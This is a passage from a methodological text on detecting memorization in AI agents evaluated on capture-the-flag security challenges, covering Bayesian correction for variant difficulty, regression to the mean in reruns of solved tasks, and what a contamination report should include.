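Often the human study is small, the unexposed model has had few runs, and the equivalence test is inconclusive. The evaluator can still estimate the added difficulty and account for the uncertainty in that estimate when estimating memorization. A Bayesian estimate does this by starting with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and updating it with new data.

Suppose 20 people on each version took about equally long, and raters found no important differences. Neither result can be converted directly into a difference in solve rate. But the evaluator may have earlier variants that passed the same two checks and were later tested on unexposed models. If the true added difficulty of those variants averaged zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that distribution is a reasonable prior for the new variant.

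An unexposed model then solves the original in 60 of 100 runs and the variant in 54. The measured difference is 6 points, with a standard error of 7.0. The combined estimate weights each source by one over its squared uncertainty:

**added difficulty = (0/10² + 6/7²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/7²) ≈ 4.0 points**

The uncertainty is 1 ÷ √(1/10² + 1/7²), or about 5.7 points. The 90% interval runs from about −5 to 13 points. It extends past the 10-point margin, so the result doesn't establish that the versions are close enough.

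Suppose the suspect model scores 70% on the original and 50% on the variant, with 100 runs on each. The drop is 20 points, with a standard error of 6.8. Subtracting the added difficulty leaves 16 points of lost recall, with a standard error of √(6.8² + 5.7²), or 8.9 points. The 90% interval is 1 to 31 points. An evaluator who assumed the versions were equally hard would have reported 20 points, with an interval of 9 to 31.

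The prior is partly a judgement, so the evaluator should show how much it matters:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Added difficulty | Lost recall | 90% interval for lost recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.0 | 18.0 | 5 to 31 |
| 10 points | 4.0 | 16.0 | 1 to 31 |
| 20 points | 5.3 | 14.7 | −1 to 30 |

The estimate of lost recall changes little, but whether the interval includes zero depends on how much the evaluator trusts the earlier variants.

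The calculation also assumes that the perturbation lowers the suspect model's score by as many points as it lowered the unexposed model's. Subtracting the fall on fresh challenges relies on a similar assumption. Drug trials without a placebo must assume that the existing drug works as well as it did in earlier trials, and FDA's 2016 guidance describes a cautious method that can be seen as allowing for some error in that assumption. The method is equivalent to adding the two uncertainties directly, without squaring them first. In this example, the combined uncertainty becomes 12.5 points instead of 8.9, and the interval for lost recall widens to between −5 and 37 points.

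## Interpreting and reporting a fall in solve rate

The reverse-engineering experiment by Benkraouda and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell how much of a fall in solve rate comes from lost recall, added difficulty or chance, even when the change to the challenge is as small as a new title or description.

### The experiment

The researchers gave nine models one attempt at each of 88 challenges, 27 from picoCTF and 61 from NYU-CTF, with a budget of $3 per attempt. They then changed the names or descriptions by hand and had three of the models retry the challenges they had solved. The table gives the fall in solve rate in percentage points. Codex here is a GPT-5.3 model specialized for programming.

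| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Codex | 5 | 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

Benkraouda and colleagues don't give the number of challenges behind each figure, but the NYU-CTF percentages fit 26 solved challenges for Opus 4.7, 16 for Codex and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's 30-point fall would then be six challenges, and each fall on picoCTF would be a single challenge. GPT-5's six losses out of 20 are not significantly different from Opus 4.7's two out of 26 (p is about 0.06), so GPT-5 may not be more sensitive to renaming than Opus 4.7.

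The researchers also asked the models for each challenge's flag, giving them only the description. Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). The researchers counted an answer as a partial match if it shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. By that measure, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each matched 25.9% of the picoCTF flags, and Codex matched 18.5%. On NYU-CTF, no model produced an exact flag, and no model's partial match rate exceeded 3.3%.

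An exact match is strong evidence of memorization, but a partial match is much weaker evidence, because many flags spell out a phrase about the challenge and a model could guess part of it. For example, Lee and colleagues describe an NYU-CTF challenge called target_practice, whose description includes an instruction to aim carefully. Its flag spells "you're a master aimer" with digits in place of some letters.

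The two tests seem to conflict, since the solve rate fell more where the models recalled almost no flags. Neither test covers every form of memorization. A model may remember the method without being able to recite the flag, and it can recall the flag if it recognizes the program, whatever the challenge's title. Milner and colleagues describe a run on another set of picoCTF challenges in which DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine. The model called the challenge well-known and gave the correct flag anyway.

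### Did the difficulty stay the same?

Benkraouda and colleagues had good reasons for their design. The developers of EnIGMA, an AI agent for security challenges, had looked for contamination by testing it on challenges published after the model's training ended. Benkraouda and colleagues rightly object that this compares different challenges, so a difference in difficulty can look like contamination. Lee and colleagues, for instance, supported their comparison of old and live challenges with the weights that CTFtime gives to whole competitions, but a competition's weight is a poor measure of how hard any one challenge is.

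Benkraouda and colleagues also point out that heavy rewriting can distort a task. They left the program unchanged, so any reference solution for the original also works on the variant. A solver who ignored the title and description would face the same task.

But agents read the title and description, and the researchers report no separate check that the new titles and descriptions were as helpful as the originals. The title of one NYU-CTF challenge, whataxor, suggests the XOR operation, so an agent might look for XOR straight away but take longer under a neutral title. In a different category of challenge, the description of target_practice ends with "This pwnie can JUMP!", and the solution is to make the program jump to a function that prints the flag. A plainly worded paraphrase could easily lose that clue. Renaming identifiers barely mattered in the experiment by Honarvar and colleagues,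 but those were names inside the code.

The challenge titles might explain some of the gap between the two sets. Benkraouda and colleagues list the picoCTF challenges under numbered labels such as 2025q-rev-10. If agents saw only those labels, renaming a picoCTF challenge couldn't have removed a hint. Listing the hints in each pair would have settled this with little effort.

Still, the claim that difficulty stayed fixed is plausible for most of the challenges, and added difficulty is probably not the main problem with the results.

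### Rerunning only what the model had solved

The bigger problem is that some of the successes that got challenges into the test were lucky.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easier challenges and a 50% chance of solving each of 50 harder ones. On the first attempt, it solves about 45 of the easier challenges and 25 of the harder ones, or 70 in total. If the evaluator reruns those 70 unchanged, the model will solve, on average, 40.5 of the easier ones and 12.5 of the harder ones, or 53 in total. The solve rate on those 70 challenges appears to have fallen from 100% to 76%, although the challenges and anything the model has memorized about them are the same.

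In general, if *p* is the model's chance of solving a challenge,

**expected solve rate on the rerun = average of *p*² ÷ average of *p***

where both averages cover the whole original set. The rerun reaches 100% only if the model always solves some challenges and never solves the others. With the mixture above, a model would fail at least six of 20 unchanged challenges about 35% of the time, so GPT-5's result after renaming is well within the range of luck.

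Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean* gives a medical example. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are worst, so many of them would improve even if the treatment did nothing. A control group that gets a placebo shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

#### How large the effect is in practice

*ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, includes three identical runs of an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first two columns of figures below come from those runs. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the chance that the agent would solve a task in one run if it had solved it in another. This chance is a range because the counts don't show how many tasks the agent solved exactly twice.

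| Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Solved again on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 32 | 7 of 32 | 66–74% |
| Medium | 18 of 41 | 6 of 41 | 60–71% |
| Hard | 11 of 34 | 1 of 34 | 23–57% |

The fall from 100% is large everywhere and largest on the hard tasks, which fits the bigger falls on NYU-CTF.

A much larger study, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), ran several agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks and found that a stronger agent is more consistent. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% of them five times out of five. Those figures imply that its solve rate would fall by at least 18 points if it were rerun only on the tasks it had solved in one earlier run. For another agent, which solved 63.5% on average and 49.1% five times out of five, the fall would be at least 6 points.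 Setting the models' temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness in their output) to zero didn't make the runs identical.

The effect may be smaller for security challenges. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which tested ten agents on ten challenges, reports that results in its pilot experiments generally varied little between runs. But it scored partial progress, and that score can stay much the same even when an agent gets the flag in one run and narrowly misses it in the next.

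Benkraouda and colleagues' own data are a better guide. They ran four models on the unmodified challenges under four prompting strategies (different instructions for how to reason). Of the cases that a model solved under at least one strategy, it solved 72% under all four and 10% under only one. These figures imply that a model that solved a challenge under one strategy would solve it under another about 90–92% of the time. If the inferred counts are right, the models in the perturbation test kept about 90% of their solves across both sets and both kinds of change, so they lost about the same share when a challenge was renamed or paraphrased as they would when the prompting strategy changed.

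This comparison is rough because it includes a fourth model and because changing the prompt may do more than add random variation, so luck alone could account for less than 8–10 points. Still, the perturbation test provides little evidence that the models did worse because they couldn't recall the original title or description. Benkraouda and colleagues' more cautious conclusion that most solves survive the changes is well supported, though some of those solves may still have relied on recall.

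#### Gains that the test couldn't detect

Testing only solved challenges also hides any that became easier. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematics and general-knowledge questions while keeping the answers the same, and found that rewording often turned wrong answers into right ones. Mistral-7B, a small, old model, solved 45 of 500 hard mathematics problems as originally worded. It got each of the 45 wrong in at least one rewording, but got 188 of the other 455 right in at least one.

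An evaluator who reworded only the 45 solved problems would have seen many losses and no gains. These numbers are high partly because each problem had about 20 rewordings on average, which gave the model many chances to succeed or fail. An evaluator who modifies only solved challenges could also miss gains, since a clearer description could help an agent solve a challenge it had failed.

### Running the originals again

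The remedy is to rerun the originals alongside the variants, under the same conditions and the same number of times. The evaluator can still use the first attempt to choose which challenges to include, but compares only the new runs. Honarvar and colleagues did this after choosing challenges that strong models could already solve.

This wouldn't have been very expensive. The NYU-CTF figures imply 62 combinations of model and solved challenge. Running each combination five times on the original and five times on each of the two modified versions would take 930 runs and cost less than $2,800 at $3 per run. Including some challenges the models had failed would cost more but would also reveal gains.

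With the extra runs, the evaluator can divide the fall among its causes. Suppose GPT-5 had solved 80% of the reruns on the originals and 70% on the renamed versions, and unexposed models did 4 points worse on the renamed versions. Of the apparent 30-point fall, 20 points would come from selecting lucky successes, 4 from added difficulty, and the remaining 6 from lost recall, before allowing for the uncertainty in each figure.

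Changing the flag would have provided another kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on difficulty. If an agent without internet access submits the original flag on the variant, it has almost certainly memorized that flag, provided the flag is too long to guess and appears nowhere in the variant's files. The evaluator should therefore record every wrong submission. If the old flag isn't among them, that proves little, because the model may have noticed that the challenge was different or remembered only the method.

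### When the two versions don't match

If the variant falls outside the equivalence margin, or the data can't show that it falls inside, the evaluator has four reasonable options.

The best option is usually to repair the variant, if the evaluator can identify the cause, such as a missing hint or an extra file to search. The decision should depend on evidence from raters, people and unexposed models, never on the suspect model's score. After the repair, the evaluator needs to use new runs to repeat every check that the repair could affect. Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. A variant whose true difference is exactly at the margin has about a 5% chance of passing one equivalence test, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that evaluators who refine a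 test protocol record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and the same record would be useful for variants.

If the evaluator has many pairs, dropping a bad one may take less work than repairing it. The evaluator should set the rule for dropping pairs before running the suspect model, and should report how many pairs the rule removed. Dropping pairs can also make the remaining ones look better matched than they are. Suppose a tool produces variants that are 10 points harder on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the evaluator's measurements have a standard error of 10, about what 50 runs per version would give. A pair with a measured difference of zero then has an expected true difference of 5 points, because the measurement probably understated the difference.

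The best-known example of this comes from image recognition. Researchers built a new version of the ImageNet test set and matched it to the old one by the share of people who agreed with each picture's label. About ten people had judged each picture, so the shares were noisy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) remeasured the shares with 40 people per picture and found averages of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. The new pictures were harder, although the sets had looked well matched. An evaluator who drops pairs should likewise remeasure the remaining pairs with new runs.

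The third option is to keep the variant and subtract the measured difference in difficulty. Engstrom and colleagues made a similar correction for the new ImageNet test, on which models had scored 11.7 points lower than on the old one. The correction left 3.6 points unexplained, give or take 1.5. Without it, someone might have attributed the whole fall to models having adapted too closely to the old test. For security challenges, the correction has to come from unexposed models or fresh controls.

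When no suitable model exists and the evaluator has only ratings and a small human study, it is best to report a range. Suppose the solve rate falls by 20 points over enough runs to ignore chance, and the evidence suggests the variant is anywhere from 5 points easier to 15 points harder. Lost recall then lowered the solve rate by 5 to 25 points. The evaluator can also report the break-even point, which is the added difficulty that would explain the entire fall (20 points here), so that readers can judge whether it is believable. If the plausible range reached 20 points or more, the evaluator couldn't tell from the test whether the model had lost any recall.

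### What to report

Existing reporting standards cover parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a statement of whether anyone tested for contamination and what they found. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a form that also asks for the number of items and an interval for each subgroup, and asks whether the subgroups were part of the benchmark or were chosen before or after scoring. Evaluators can enter "unknown" if they explain why, and in one example the reason is that developers report their own training cutoffs and nobody else can verify them.

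Neither standard is specific to modified challenges. A report on one should include:

- **The claim:** the solvers, tools, budget and margin, and when the evaluator fixed them.
- **The changes:** everything that differs between the versions, including earlier revisions and the reasons for them.
- **The solution checks:** how often each reference solution worked and whether the variant rejected the old flag.
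- **Known differences:** hints, shortcuts and extra work that remain on one side.
- **Human results:** the number of people, their experience, their times and how many didn't finish.
- **Unexposed models:** why the evaluator believes they are unexposed, and the number of solves and attempts on each version.
- **The suspect model:** how the evaluator chose the challenges, whether the originals were rerun, the number of solves and attempts on each version, the routes to the flag, and any submissions of the old flag.
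- **Excluded data:** dropped pairs, refusals and crashed runs, with reasons.
- **The estimates:** added difficulty and lost recall, with intervals and the assumptions behind them.

The raw counts are the most important figures to report, because a reader who prefers a different margin or statistical method can use them to redo the analysis. If only percentages are given, as with the NYU-CTF results, readers have to guess the counts.

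#### A report for Dynastic

Here is a short version for Dynastic. Its descriptions of the changes match the variant developed so far, its test results are invented, and its solve rates come from the earlier Bayesian example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Solve rates differ by less than 10 points for unexposed agents with a command line, Python, 200,000 tokens, three submissions and no internet access. Fixed before editing. |
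| Changes | New message, flag and function names. The shift starts at 7 instead of 0. The first revision of the story restored a hint at the Caesar cipher. |
| Solution checks | Each solution worked in 20 of 20 runs. The variant rejected the old flag. The published script printed text in which every letter was off by 7. |
| Known differences | Solvers of the variant must notice one more number in the script. |
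| Human results | 20 people per version, all of whom finished. The median time was 5% longer on the variant, with a 90% interval from 30% shorter to 58% longer. |
| Unexposed model | 60 of 100 on the original and 54 of 100 on the variant. The developer's stated training cutoff is earlier than the competition, but outsiders can't verify it. |
| Suspect model | 70 of 100 on the original and 50 of 100 on the variant, with no selection on earlier success. Every solve used the intended route. Four failed runs on the variant submitted the old flag. |
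| Excluded data | None. |
| Added difficulty | 4 points, with a 90% interval from −5 to 13, using a prior from earlier variants. Equivalence not established. |
| Lost recall | 16 points, with a 90% interval from 1 to 31, or from −5 to 37 by the more cautious method. |
| Conclusion | The model has memorized the original flag. Recall probably raised its solve rate on the original, but the amount is very uncertain. |

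The four submissions of the old flag establish memorization even though the equivalence test was inconclusive, but they don't show how much the model depended on memorization. If a decision required knowing this, running each of the two models 500 times on each version would narrow the first interval for lost recall to about 7 points either side of the estimate.
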